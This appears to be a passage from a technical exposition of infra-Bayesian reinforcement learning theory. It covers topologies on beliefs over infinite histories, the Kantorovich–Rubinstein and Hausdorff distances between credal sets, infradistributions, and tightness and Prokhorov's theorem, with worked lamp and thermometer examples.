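Let π be the policy "always L", and let πₙ press L before step n and R from then on. In μ₁, π and πₙ give every history of length n or less the same probability. Each cylinder set therefore has the same probability under πₙ as under π for all large enough n, so the interaction measures μ₁^πₙ converge weakly to μ₁^π.

The measures πₙ don't get any closer to π in total variation. The event "the agent presses R at some point" has probability 1 under πₙ and 0 under π, so the distance is 1 for every n. The measures don't converge to anything else either. If n < m, the event "the first press of R is at step n" has probability 1 under πₙ and 0 under πₘ, so any two of them are also at distance 1. The set of all beliefs about destinies is therefore not compact in total variation.

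The agent's expected discounted utility is 0.8 under π and 0.8 − 0.3γ^n under πₙ. At γ = 0.9, the utility under πₙ is about 0.695 for n = 10 and 0.798 for n = 50. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between the two beliefs is γ^n, so it shrinks at the same rate as the loss in utility. The next section covers this distance.

### Why crisp causal laws are continuous

A crisp causal law Λ sends each policy π to the closed convex hull of the measures μ^π, where μ ranges over a set E of environments. To say that Λ is continuous, we need a distance between credal sets. The *Hausdorff distance* between two closed sets is the smallest r such that every point of either set is within r of some point of the other. Such an r exists when the space is compact. This distance depends on the metric for individual measures, and here we use one for weak convergence. In Proposition 1 of an introduction to credal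 sets, Gelb claims that every crisp causal law is continuous when policies are deterministic and A and O are finite.

Suppose policies π_k converge to π in the product topology, and fix a depth T. From some k onwards, π_k agrees with π on all histories shorter than T, so in every environment μ the measures μ^π_k and μ^π give each history of length T the same probability. Let g be a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 in the metric γ^t. The values of g differ by at most γ^T on destinies that begin with the same history of length T. Its expectations under μ^π_k and μ^π therefore differ by at most γ^T.

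The bound γ^T is the same for every environment in E, so μ^π_k and μ^π are within γ^T of each other for every μ in E. Taking mixtures with the same weights on both sides preserves this bound, and so does taking limits of those mixtures. Hence the Hausdorff distance between Λ(π_k) and Λ(π) is at most γ^T, which tends to 0 as T grows.

In the proof, Gelb derives this bound but then infers convergence of the sets from convergence in each environment, without noting that the bound is uniform. The argument needs this uniformity because without it the worst case can jump even though the expected utility converges in every environment, as happened with the unbounded counter.

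The argument extends to randomised policies. *Proof Section to An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* proves the result for a single environment by factoring the environment part out of each history's probability and bounding it by a constant. Since an environment part is at most 1, we can use the constant 1 for all environments at once. The total change in the probabilities of histories of length T is then at most the sum of the changes in their policy parts. There are finitely many such histories, so this sum tends to 0.

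#### The topology in the statement of the theorem

The proposition is false in total variation for every nonempty set of environments if the agent has at least two actions. With the late-deviation policies, every member of Λ(πₙ) gives probability 1 to the event that the agent presses R at some point, and every member of Λ(π) gives it probability 0. The Hausdorff distance between Λ(πₙ) and Λ(π) based on total variation is therefore 1 for every n.

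Gelb's main text nevertheless introduces a Hausdorff total variation metric for credal sets over destinies, and states the proposition for the topologies discussed there. The proof uses Lipschitz test functions and the weak topology, which is the right one, so the proposition should name it. The main text also defines total variation distance as half the sum of |P₁(x) − P₂(x)| over all points x. This formula suits finite sets, but summing over single destinies would give 0 for the two lamps under "always L", although their total variation distance is 1.

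For a fixed finite horizon, there are finitely many histories, so weak convergence and convergence in total variation are the same.

### What weak closeness leaves out

Kosoy and Appel give a conceptual reason for choosing the weak topology. If two beliefs make nearly the same predictions until some extremely late step and then diverge, they are close in the weak topology but can be as far apart as possible in total variation. Kosoy and Appel argue that total variation requires a perfect match between the world and some hypothesis, which an agent can't expect when the truth is not among its hypotheses. Weak closeness requires only accurate predictions up to a distant horizon, which can move further out as the approximation improves. They compare this to a discounted utility, which gives little weight to very late events.

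The comparison works well for a fixed discount factor. If two beliefs agree on the first n steps, their expected discounted lamp utilities differ by at most γ^n, however they differ afterwards. More generally, the weak topology is the coarsest one in which the expectation of every continuous utility is a continuous function of the belief, so it is exactly as fine as an agent with a continuous utility needs.

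The argument is weaker when γ approaches 1, as it does in the definition of learning. With a deviation at step n = 100, the loss in the lamp example is about 0.000008 at γ = 0.9 but 0.297 at γ = 0.9999. The loss tends to 0 as n grows with γ fixed, but to 0.3 as γ approaches 1 with n fixed. An agent that believes that "always L" lights the lamp with probability 0.81 instead of 0.80 makes a different kind of error, which misstates its expected utility by 0.01 at every γ. Both errors vanish in the weak topology, the first as n grows and the second as 0.81 moves towards 0.80, but only the second vanishes uniformly in γ. Weak closeness therefore does not guarantee good learning, and regret bounds have to control the delay separately.

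The weak topology is unsuitable at any discount factor for an agent that cares whether the lamp ever lights, because its definition leaves out the far future. The choice of topology determines which beliefs count as similar, and it encodes an assumption about what the agent wants.

The choice also affects which beliefs a credal set can represent. The set of all distributions under which the lamp is certain to light exactly once is closed in total variation, so requiring only that kind of closure would preserve the agent's certainty that the lamp will light, which the weak closure loses. However, no distribution in the set would then attain the worst-case discounted utility of 0.

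Kosoy and Appel's other reason is convenience. In the weak topology, the continuous linear functionals on the space of signed measures are exactly the integrals of continuous functions. The expectation of some continuous utility can therefore separate a weakly closed convex set from any signed measure outside it, so worst-case expectations of continuous utilities completely determine a credal set. Under the total variation norm, many more linear functionals are continuous, including the probability of every event, and two different closed convex sets can give every continuous utility the same worst-case expectation. The set for "exactly one light" and its weak closure are an example.

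## The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between beliefs

Weak convergence defines what it means for a sequence of beliefs to approach a limit, but it doesn't measure how close each belief is to that limit. The *Kantorovich–Rubinstein (KR) distance* does, and a short formula gives its exact value on the history space.

### Moving probability and comparing expectations

A belief is like one unit of sand spread over the destinies. Turning μ into ν means moving sand, and moving an amount p over a distance d takes p × d units of work. A *coupling* is a plan for the move, formally a probability measure on pairs of destinies (x, y) in which x has distribution μ and y has distribution ν. The KR distance is the lowest expected value of d(x, y) over all couplings. Computer scientists also call it the earth mover's distance (Mathey-Prevot and Valette, 2021, *Wasserstein distance and metric trees*).

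The other definition compares expectations, taking the largest value of ∫f dμ − ∫f dν over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1. This value can't exceed the transport cost, because under any coupling the difference is the expected value of f(x) − f(y), which is at most the expected value of d(x, y). By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the largest difference equals the lowest transport cost. Suppose a carrier charges f(x) for each unit of sand it collects at x and refunds f(y) when it delivers the unit to y. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the net charge per unit is at most d(x, y), so hiring the carrier never costs more than moving the sand ourselves. By the theorem, the carrier can choose prices that earn it the full cost of our cheapest plan.

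The second definition depends only on the signed measure μ − ν, which has total mass zero. It therefore gives a norm on all signed measures of total mass zero, as *Amenability, Optimal Transport and Abstract Ergodic Theorems* (2025) explains. If the total masses differ, we also have to bound f, because adding a large constant to f could make the gap arbitrarily large. The usual bound is −1 ≤ f ≤ 1. It does not change the distance between two probability measures on the history space, because destinies are at most 1 apart and subtracting a constant therefore brings any 1-Lipschitz function into this range. *Limit theorems for translation flows* (2012) states that the bounded version equals the transport cost on every bounded metric space, but this requires a diameter of at most 2. For two point masses at distance 5, the transport cost is 5, but a function with values between −1 and 1 separates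 them by at most 2.

### A formula for destinies

With d(h, h′) = γ^t, the distance is

KR(μ, ν) = Σ ((γ^n − γ^(n+1))/2) · |μ(v) − ν(v)|,

where the sum runs over all n ≥ 0 and all histories v of length n+1, and μ(v) is the probability of the cylinder set of v. For each n, half the sum of |μ(v) − ν(v)| is d_(n+1), the total variation distance between the two beliefs about the first n+1 steps. We can therefore also write

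KR(μ, ν) = (1−γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

The KR distance is thus a discounted average of the total variation distances at every horizon, with the same weights as the discounted lamp utility.

Kloeckner (2013), in *A geometric study of Wasserstein spaces*, proves a formula of this kind for every compact space that satisfies the strong triangle inequality. The balls of such a space form a tree, which here is the tree of histories. If the edge between a history of length n and its extension has length (γ^n − γ^(n+1))/2, then the path between two destinies that first differ at step t has length γ^t. Any transport plan must move at least |μ(v) − ν(v)| of mass across the edge above v, and an optimal plan moves exactly that much. Evans and Matsen found the formula for finite trees. Mathey-Prevot and Valette extend it to more general trees, with one proof using Lipschitz functions and another using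 an algorithm. On the history space, Lipschitz functions and the algorithm together prove both the formula and the duality theorem.

To bound the distance from below, let f(h) be the sum over n of ±(γ^n − γ^(n+1))/2. The nth sign is plus if μ gives the first n+1 pairs of h at least as much probability as ν does, and minus otherwise. Two destinies that first differ at step t have the same signs for n < t. Each later term differs by at most γ^n − γ^(n+1), and these differences add up to at most γ^t. So f is 1-Lipschitz, and its expectations under μ and ν differ by the sum in the formula.

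To bound the distance from above, we construct a coupling for each depth T. Within each history of length T, we pair as much of μ's probability with ν's as possible. We then pair what remains within each history of length T−1, and continue up to the empty history. For every history v of length at most T, the probability paired inside v is the smaller of μ(v) and ν(v). The probability that x and y differ somewhere in their first k steps is then d_k for every k up to T, and no coupling can make it lower. The expected distance therefore exceeds the value in the formula by at most γ^T, which tends to 0 as T grows.

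Suppose μ and ν each put probability 1 on a single destiny, and the two destinies first differ at step t. Then d_k is 0 for k ≤ t and 1 for k > t, so the formula gives (1−γ)(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …) = γ^t, which is the distance between the destinies. For "always L" and the policy that switches to R at step n, d_k takes the same values with t = n, so the distance is γ^n, as stated earlier.

The two lamps under "always L" give a less trivial case. With γ = 0.5, the contributions are:

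| Horizon k | d_k | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.25 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.396 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.0625 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.03125 | 0.017 |
| 6 and more | 0.557 and above | 0.03125 in all | 0.019 |

The total is about 0.365. This lies between the difference in expected lamp utility, 0.3, and the total variation distance over whole destinies, 1.

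### Weak convergence and signed measures

Since d_T never decreases as T grows, the formula implies that

γ^(T−1) d_T ≤ KR(μ, ν) ≤ d_T + γ^T.

The KR distance therefore tends to 0 exactly when d_T tends to 0 for every fixed T, which is weak convergence. The guarantee from the left inequality weakens quickly as the horizon grows. At γ = 0.9, a KR distance of 0.001 means that the beliefs about the first 10 steps differ by at most 0.0026 in total variation, but for the first 50 steps the bound is 0.17.

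On other compact metric spaces, the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem implies that, for every ε > 0, there is a finite list of 1-Lipschitz functions with values in [−1, 1] such that every other such function is uniformly within ε of one on the list. If beliefs converge weakly, the expectations of the listed functions converge, so the largest difference in expectations over all such functions tends to 0. Conversely, every continuous function is a uniform limit of Lipschitz functions, so KR convergence implies weak convergence.

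Both arguments replace one function by another that is within ε of it, which changes an integral by at most ε times the total variation norm of the measure. For signed measures this norm may be unbounded, and the equivalence can fail. Let h be a destiny and let hₙ be destinies with d(hₙ, h) = γ^n. Consider the signed measures

mₙ = γ^(−n/2)(δ_(hₙ) − δ_h),

where δ_h puts mass 1 on h. The KR norm of mₙ is γ^(−n/2) × γ^n = γ^(n/2), which tends to 0. But the function √d(·, h) is continuous, and its integral is γ^(−n/2) × γ^(n/2) = 1 for every n, so the measures don't converge weakly to zero. At γ = 0.9 and n = 100, mₙ moves a mass of about 194 over a distance of about 0.000027. The cost is only about 0.005, yet the integral of √d is still 1. This function is not Lipschitz, because it shrinks like (√γ)^n between destinies that are γ^n apart.

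On a compact space, the two topologies agree on any set of measures whose total variation norms are bounded. *Local well-posedness for a novel nonlocal model for cell-cell adhesion* (2024) cites this as a textbook theorem. The bound isn't enough on a space that is not compact. *On a Schur-like property for spaces of measures* (2017) describes a bounded set of signed measures on the natural numbers where the topologies differ. Afonin and Bogachev (2022), in *Kantorovich type topologies on spaces of measures and convergence of barycenters*, prove that the topologies agree if the set is also uniformly tight, meaning that for every ε > 0, one compact set holds all but ε of the mass of every measure. They also show that the topologies agree on nonnegative measures without either condition.

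Afonin and Bogachev note that, on the space of all signed measures, neither topology is finer than the other in nontrivial cases. On a compact space, though, every weakly convergent sequence also converges in KR norm, since its norms are bounded by the uniform boundedness principle. There, weak convergence can fail to imply KR convergence only for nets, which generalise sequences and which we need to describe the weak topology on the space of signed measures.

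The signed measures are also incomplete in the KR norm. The partial sums m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ form a Cauchy sequence, because the norms γ^(n/2) have a finite sum. But a limit would have to put mass γ^(−n/2) near each hₙ, and no finite signed measure can do that. *Homogenisation of dynamical optimal transport on periodic graphs* (2021) similarly notes that the KR norm is the norm of a dual space strictly larger than the space of finite measures.

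These facts affected the foundations of infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Appel's post on the basic theory of infradistributions uses signed measures and originally defined the KR metric on them. They later deleted the definition and noted that weak convergence was the right concept. When they extended the theory to Polish spaces, they replaced the signed measures with a-measures, whose measure part is nonnegative, and this let them use the KR metric again.

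### Distances between credal sets

The Hausdorff distance extends the KR distance from single beliefs to credal sets. Suppose the agent always presses L and knows that the lamp can light only at step 0, with some probability p. The KR distance between two such beliefs, with probabilities p and q, is |p − q|, and a credal set is an interval of probabilities.

The Hausdorff distance between the intervals [0.3, 0.9] and [0.7, 0.9] is 0.4. Every point of the shorter interval lies in the longer one, and the point of the longer interval farthest from the shorter one is 0.3, which is 0.4 away from 0.7. In general, the Hausdorff distance between two intervals is the larger of the gap between their lower endpoints and the gap between their upper endpoints.

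These gaps are also differences in worst-case expectation. If the utility is 1 when the lamp lights and 0 otherwise, the worst cases are 0.3 and 0.7. If it is 1 when the lamp stays dark and 0 otherwise, both worst cases are 0.1. On any compact metric space, the Hausdorff distance between two credal sets equals the largest difference between their worst-case expectations over all 1-Lipschitz functions. The difference is never more than the distance, because if the sets are within r of each other, then for the worst member of either set, the other set has a member whose expectation is at most r higher. The proof of the reverse inequality uses a minimax theorem.

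*Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) applies the easy inequality to systems with uncertain disturbances, and notes that the bound still holds when a controller optimises its actions. Similarly, if two causal laws give credal sets within r of each other for every policy, then for a 1-Lipschitz utility, the best utility our agent can guarantee differs by at most r between the two laws.

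We can also use the KR distance to define a credal set containing every belief within r of a reference belief. This set represents the hypothesis that the reference is approximately right. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) considers such sets for beliefs over Euclidean space. For a convex Lipschitz loss, the worst expected loss over the set is the expected loss under the reference plus r times the Lipschitz constant, because we can shift every point in a direction where the loss rises at nearly its maximum rate.

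On the history space the same expression is only an upper bound on the loss. For example, the discounted lamp utility is 1-Lipschitz, so on the ball of radius 0.05 around μ₁ under "always L", the agent is guaranteed at least 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. The true worst case is slightly higher, because moving probability lowers utility at the full rate only if the probability is moved from a destiny in which the lamp stays lit forever after some step, and μ₁ gives such destinies probability 0.

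### Infradistributions and the penalty on large functions

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures (m, b), where m is a nonnegative measure and b is utility already secured. The distance between (m, b) and (m′, b′) is the KR distance between m and m′, with f bounded by 1, plus |b − b′|. The masses of m and m′ can differ, so a transport plan must be able to create or destroy mass, with a penalty of 1 per unit. *Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance and barycenter for finitely supported measures* (2021) gives a tree formula for such plans with an adjustable penalty. For a penalty of 1 on the history space, the formula adds half the difference in total mass to the earlier sum. For example, the distance between a point mass of 1 and the zero measure is 1, with one half from the earlier sum and one half from the added term.

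Kosoy and Appel also defined a distance directly on expectations. If h(f) and h′(f) are the worst-case expectations of f under two infradistributions, their *infra-KR distance* is the supremum of

|h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖)

over all bounded Lipschitz functions f, where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant and ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value. For single probability distributions this is the ordinary KR distance. The proof page *LBIT Proofs 6: Propositions 39–47* shows that it is at least the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of a-measures and at most twice that distance.

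The factor of 2 is unnecessary. Let a be the denominator above. If (m, b) and (m′, b′) are within r of each other, then m(f) + b and m′(f) + b′ differ by at most a times the KR distance between m and m′, plus |b − b′|. Since a is at least 1, this is at most a × r. On a compact space, the infra-KR distance therefore equals the Hausdorff distance.

Appel later found that this metric gives the wrong topology and replaced ‖f‖ by ‖f‖² in the denominator. Any power above 1 would work. For example, on a space with a single point, a function is just a number c. Let h(c) = c, and let hₙ(c) be the smaller of c and n. In terms of a-measures, hₙ adds (0, n) to h, which has no probability and a secured utility of n. The two functions agree for c ≤ n, so hₙ should converge to h. But under the original metric, their distance is the supremum of (c − n)/c over c > n, which is 1 for every n. With the squared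 norm, the ratio (c − n)/c² is largest at c = 2n, where it equals 1/(4n), so the distance tends to 0.

The correction does not affect credal sets on the history space. Adding a constant to f shifts their worst-case expectations by that constant, and multiplying f by a positive factor scales them by that factor, so the values for small functions determine those for large ones. Both versions of the metric give the Hausdorff distance.

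### What the metric adds to weak convergence

Proofs that an optimal policy exists need only weak convergence, so deleting the KR metric from the basic theory cost nothing there. The metric is useful when we need to know the size of an error. Suppose that, after every history and action, the observation probabilities of two environments are within ε of each other in total variation. Under the same policy, we can couple the two interactions so that, as long as they have agreed so far, they also agree on the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. Then d_n is at most 1 − (1−ε)^n, and the formula gives

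KR ≤ ε / (1 − γ + γε).

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the distance is at most 0.092, so the error in the expectation of every 1-Lipschitz utility is also at most 0.092.

The metric also determines how many beliefs an agent would have to store to approximate all of them to a given accuracy. Kloeckner proves that covering the beliefs on a compact space of dimension D with balls of radius ε takes, very roughly, at least exp(ε^(−D)) balls. For the two-button agent, D = ln 4 / ln(1/γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5 but about 13 at γ = 0.9. The number grows this fast because accuracy ε requires specifying the probabilities of all 4^n histories of length n, where γ^n is about ε.

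All these numbers depend on γ, so the metric should use the agent's own discount factor. But this makes the bounds weak for patient agents. For two lamps that light with probability 0.80 and 0.81, the expected utilities differ by only 0.01, but the KR distance tends to 1 as γ approaches 1, because d_T tends to 1 as T grows.

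## Tightness, Prokhorov's theorem and compact sets of beliefs

A set of beliefs is compact in the weak topology if every sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges weakly to a member. An agent that plans for the worst case needs compactness because otherwise there may be no worst belief. If A and O are finite, every credal set is compact. If the observations are unbounded, compactness requires an extra condition called tightness.

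### What compactness provides

The expectation of a continuous utility is a continuous function of the belief, so it has a minimum on any nonempty compact set of beliefs. Suppose L lights the lamp with a fixed probability p, and the agent knows only that p is more than 0.3 and at most 0.9. "Always L" has expected utility p, so the infimum over these beliefs is 0.3, but no belief in the set attains it. If we include p = 0.3, the set becomes compact and the belief with p = 0.3 attains the minimum.

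Compactness also connects long finite horizons to infinite ones. Denis, Hu and Peng (2008) study worst-case expectations for financial risk in *Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation*. They prove that if closed events F₁, F₂, … shrink to an event F, then the highest probability that any belief in a compact set gives to Fₙ converges to the highest that any gives to F. For each n, some belief in the set nearly attains the highest probability of Fₙ, and by compactness a subsequence of these beliefs converges weakly to a belief in the set. By the portmanteau theorem, that belief gives every Fₙ, and therefore F, at least the limit of the highest probabilities.

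For example, let Fₙ be "the lamp stays dark for n steps". In the earlier set of beliefs for "exactly one light", the highest probability of Fₙ is 1 for every n, but the highest probability that the lamp stays dark forever is 0. The theorem's conclusion therefore fails for this set, though it holds for the weak closure.

### Two proofs for finite actions and observations

When A and O are finite, the set of all beliefs about destinies is compact. One proof uses the *Banach–Alaoglu theorem*, which states that the continuous linear functionals of norm at most 1 on a normed space form a weak-* compact set. We apply it to C(X), the space of continuous functions on the history space X. A functional φ of norm at most 1 assigns each f a number between −‖f‖ and ‖f‖, so φ is a point in a product of closed intervals, which is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. Linearity requires equations such as φ(f+g)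 = φ(f) + φ(g). Each equation involves finitely many coordinates and so defines a closed set, so the functionals form a closed subset of the product.

Beliefs correspond to the functionals in this set with φ(1) = 1 and φ(f) ≥ 0 whenever f ≥ 0. These conditions define a closed set, and by the Riesz–Markov theorem every functional that satisfies them is integration against a probability measure.

The other proof uses cylinder probabilities. We list all histories as v₁, v₂, … and take any sequence of beliefs μₙ. We choose a subsequence along which μₙ(v₁) converges, then a subsequence of that along which μₙ(v₂) also converges, and so on. The k-th member of the diagonal sequence is the k-th member of the k-th subsequence. Along this sequence, the probability of every history v converges to some number p(v). For the two-button agent, p(v) is the sum of p over the four one-step extensions of v,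 because the limit of a sum of four terms is the sum of their limits. The extension theorem then gives a measure with these cylinder probabilities, and convergence on cylinder sets implies weak convergence.

Pain uses a diagonal argument for every compact metric space, with a countable dense set of continuous functions instead of the cylinder sets. In both versions, finite additivity carries over to the limit automatically. *Compactify no more?*, a short note on these proofs, identifies countable additivity as the step that needs care, because it requires exchanging two limits. Compactness ensures countable additivity here, as it did in the construction of the interaction measure.

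A closed subset of a compact space is compact, and credal sets are closed by definition. So every credal set on this history space is compact, including the sets Λ(π) that a crisp causal law assigns to policies.

A compact credal set is also determined by the distributions it allows over finitely many steps. *The limit points of the strong law of large numbers* (2023) proves that two convex, weakly compact sets of distributions over sequences of real numbers are equal if they agree on every finite number of steps. This can fail without compactness. The set for "exactly one light" and its weak closure allow the same distributions over the first n steps, for every n, but the lamp is certain to light only under the first set.

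### How probability escapes

Suppose the counter, which can show any natural number, replaces the lamp, and μₙ assigns probability 1 to the first observation being n. A weak limit of any subsequence would give every first observation probability 0, so it could not have total mass 1. In the diagonal argument, p is 1 at the empty history but 0 at every longer history. This can happen because a limit of infinite sums need not equal the sum of the limits.

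The Banach–Alaoglu theorem still provides a limiting functional on the bounded continuous functions, but this functional is not integration against a countably additive measure. *Compactify no more?* gives the upper limit of f(n) as an example of such a functional, but the upper limit is not linear, since the sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … both have upper limit 1, and so does their sum. A valid example is a *Banach limit*, a linear functional that assigns every bounded sequence a value between its lower and upper limits.

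For the counter, a credal set can be closed without being compact. For example, the set of all distributions over the first observation n is closed and convex, but the utility 1/(n+1) has a worst-case expected value of 0, which no distribution in the set attains.

A compact set of beliefs can allow arbitrarily large observations. Denis and colleagues consider distributions Pₙ under which the observation is n with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise. These converge weakly to the distribution that always gives 1, so adding this limit makes the set compact. But if the loss equals the observation, its expectation under Pₙ is 2 − 1/n, which approaches 2 without reaching it. Compactness guarantees that a worst case is attained if the loss is bounded and continuous, but this loss is unbounded.

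### Tightness and Prokhorov's theorem

A set of probability measures is *tight* if, for every ε > 0, some single compact set K has probability at least 1 − ε under every measure in the set. The distributions Pₙ are tight, since the numbers above N have probability less than 1/N under each of them. The point masses at 1, 2, 3, … are not tight, because every compact set of natural numbers is finite and so has probability zero under all but finitely many of them.

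By *Prokhorov's theorem*, a tight set of probability measures on any metric space has compact closure, and the converse holds on a Polish space. A credal set on a Polish history space is therefore compact exactly when it is tight. According to *New simple proofs of the Kolmogorov extension theorem and Prokhorov's theorem* (Chin, 2019), Prokhorov proved the theorem in 1956 for complete separable metric spaces.

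#### From tightness to compactness

One proof of the first direction adds points to the space to make it compact, as we did earlier with −∞ and +∞ for the thermometer. This works for any separable metric space, because every such space fits inside a countable product of copies of [0, 1]. Every sequence of beliefs then has a subsequence that converges weakly to some measure ν on the larger space. For example, the point masses at 1, 2, 3, … converge to the point mass at +∞.

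Tightness ensures that ν gives the added points probability 0. For each m, it gives us a compact set Kₘ in the original space that has probability at least 1 − 1/m under every belief in the sequence. Kₘ is still compact in the larger space, so it is closed there, and by the portmanteau theorem ν(Kₘ) is at least 1 − 1/m. The union of these sets therefore has probability 1 under ν. We can restrict ν to the original space, and the portmanteau theorem shows that the subsequence converges weakly there too.

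For sequences of real observations, Chin gives a proof without adding points to the space. A diagonal argument gives a subsequence along which the distribution of the first N observations converges for every N. Kolmogorov's extension theorem then combines the limits into one measure.

#### From compactness to tightness

Completeness matters in the second direction. If a set of beliefs has compact closure and countably many balls of radius 1/k cover the space, then some finite collection of these balls holds all but ε/2^k of the probability under every belief in the set. Otherwise, for each n we could choose a belief that leaves more than ε/2^k outside the first n balls. A weak limit of these beliefs would then leave at least that much outside every finite union, which is impossible because the balls cover the space.

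Let K be the set of points that lie, for every k, in at least one of the finitely many closed balls chosen for that k. The probability outside K is at most ε. K is closed, and for any radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover it. In a complete space, these two properties make K compact.

Some condition like completeness is necessary. The example against Kolmogorov's theorem split [0, 1] into disjoint pieces, each of which meets every Borel set of positive length. Let S be one of these pieces. The uniform distribution on S gives B ∩ S a probability equal to the length of B, for each Borel set B in [0, 1]. A compact subset of S is disjoint from the other pieces, so it has length 0 and therefore probability 0. The set containing only this distribution is thus compact but not tight.

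### A thermometer with a bounded variance

Suppose A is finite and the agent reads a thermometer with no upper or lower limit. It considers every environment in which, after every history and action, the expected squared deviation of the next reading from 20 degrees is at most 25. Markov's inequality implies that a reading differs from 20 by more than r degrees with probability at most 25/r². *TA Session on tightness of probability measures* (Sorensen, 2024) uses this argument to prove tightness for random vectors of any fixed finite dimension.

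A destiny has infinitely many readings, so we must divide the total error ε among them. If we allow an error of ε/2^(t+1) at step t, starting from t = 0, the errors add up to ε. The deviation allowed at step t is then rₜ = √(25 × 2^(t+1)/ε). The table gives some values of rₜ for ε = 0.01. The last column assumes that the expected fourth power of the deviation is at most 1875, the value for normal noise with a standard deviation of 5.

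| Step t | Error allowed | Deviation, from the variance | Deviation, from the fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 70.7 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 100 | 29.4 |
| 3 | 0.000625 | 200 | 41.6 |
| 9 | about 0.00001 | 1,600 | 118 |
| 19 | about 0.00000001 | 51,200 | 666 |

Let K be the set of destinies whose reading at every step t is within rₜ of 20. K is a product of closed intervals and copies of the finite set A, so it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. Every environment under consideration gives K probability at least 0.99, whatever the policy. Mixtures preserve this bound, and so do weak limits, because K is closed. The credal sets for all policies are therefore compact, and their union is tight.

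The intervals have to widen because, if the noise is normal and independent at each step, some reading will almost surely leave any fixed interval, so a product of identical intervals has probability 0. The moment bound can also grow with t, so a thermometer whose error variance increases by 25 at every step still gives a tight set, with wider intervals. Zhang (2021), in *The sufficient and necessary conditions of the strong law of large numbers*, proves compactness for worst-case expectations over sequences of real numbers, assuming only that each coordinate is tight on its own.

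A moment bound does not guarantee tightness when a sensor returns a continuous waveform. Let zₙ be a waveform on [0, 1] with a spike of height 1 and width 2/n at time 1/n. Every zₙ has the same maximum, so the point masses at these waveforms satisfy the same moment bounds. But the values at each fixed time tend to 0 while the maximum stays at 1, so no subsequence converges uniformly and the point masses are not tight. Tightness also requires a limit on how fast the waveform is likely to change that holds for every hypothesis, as Pain shows using the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem.

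### What tightness assumes about the world

Suppose the agent knows that the thermometer's noise is normal with mean 0 but knows nothing about its standard deviation σ. The natural set of environments, with one for each σ, is not tight, because the probability that the first reading lies in any fixed bounded interval tends to 0 as σ grows. A Bayesian who puts a prior on σ avoids the problem, because averaging over σ gives a single distribution, and every distribution on a Polish space is tight.

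Tightness requires bounds that almost certainly hold under all of the agent's hypotheses at once. Like compact almost-support, this rules out complete ignorance about an unbounded reading. Denis and colleagues give an equivalent condition for a set of beliefs to have compact closure: whenever bounded continuous losses decrease to 0 at every point, their worst-case expectations also tend to 0.

For example, let the n-th loss be 0 for readings up to n degrees, rise linearly to 1 at n+1 degrees and stay at 1 above that. For any given reading, the loss is 0 once n is large enough. Yet under complete ignorance, the worst-case expected loss is 1 for every n, so the agent would pay as much for insurance against readings above a million degrees as against readings above 30. With a tight set of beliefs, what it would pay tends to 0 as the threshold rises.

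This is a good reason to want tightness, but the agent must still choose the bounds. For a thermometer, it can base them on the sensor's range. For a quantity with no natural scale, such as the size of a future financial loss, the bounds are a substantive assumption about the world.

An agent can also start from the bounds and allow every belief that satisfies them. Given compact sets K₁, K₂, … and numbers u₁, u₂, … that tend to 0, the distributions on a Polish space that give the complement of each Kₙ probability at most uₙ form a compact credal set. Mathlib, the mathematical library of the proof checker Lean, includes a proof that this set is compact. For the thermometer, the set could contain every distribution under which, for every n, the first reading deviates from 20 by more than n degrees with probability at most 25/n². This includes all distributions that satisfy the variance bound,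 and some with infinite variance.

### The space of credal sets

When the history space is compact, the credal sets form a compact space under the Hausdorff distance. For each ε > 0, there are finitely many beliefs such that every belief is within ε of one of them. Those within ε of a given credal set form a finite set at Hausdorff distance at most ε from it. If there are N of these beliefs, there are at most 2^N − 1 such finite sets, so every sequence of credal sets has a Cauchy subsequence C₁, C₂, …. The limit of this subsequence is the set of all limits of sequences that take one belief from each Cₙ. It is convex because a mixture of two limits is the limit of the corresponding mixtures.

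In the earlier example where the lamp can light only at step 0, each credal set is an interval [a, b], so the space of all credal sets is the triangle of points (a, b) with 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 1.

An agent can have a prior over this space, just as a Bayesian has a prior over environments. The worst-case expectation of a continuous utility is a continuous function of the credal set, so its average under the prior is well defined. If the prior gives probability one half each to [0.3, 0.9] and [0.7, 0.9], the lowest probability of a light averages 0.5 and the highest averages 0.9, so the prior acts like the single credal set [0.5, 0.9]. A uniform prior over the triangle acts like [1/3, 2/3]. The set of all such priors is the space of probability measures on a compact metric space, so it is also compact.

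Averaging credal sets with fixed weights is continuous, but intersecting them is not. Suppose the agent accepts both hypotheses [0.3, 0.5] and [0.5 + 1/n, 0.9]. No probability satisfies both for any n, but as n grows the second interval converges to [0.5, 0.9], which shares the point 0.5 with the first.

If the observations are unbounded, the compact credal sets form a Polish space that is not compact, since it contains every point mass as a one-member set. A family of these credal sets has compact closure exactly when its union is tight, meaning that for each ε > 0 there is one compact set K that has probability at least 1 − ε under every measure in every hypothesis. Prokhorov's theorem for infradistributions, which a later section covers, has a similar condition.

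## Utility functions over infinite histories

A worst case exists if the set of beliefs is compact and the utility is continuous. If the utility is Lipschitz, the KR distance bounds errors in expected utility. For expected utility to exist, it is enough that the utility is bounded and *measurable*. Measurable means that for every number c, the destinies with utility above c form an event.

### What an expectation requires

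*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) starts from these minimal conditions. The value of a policy is its expected utility, and the optimal value is the supremum over all policies. For every ε > 0, some policy comes within ε of the supremum, even if no policy attains it.

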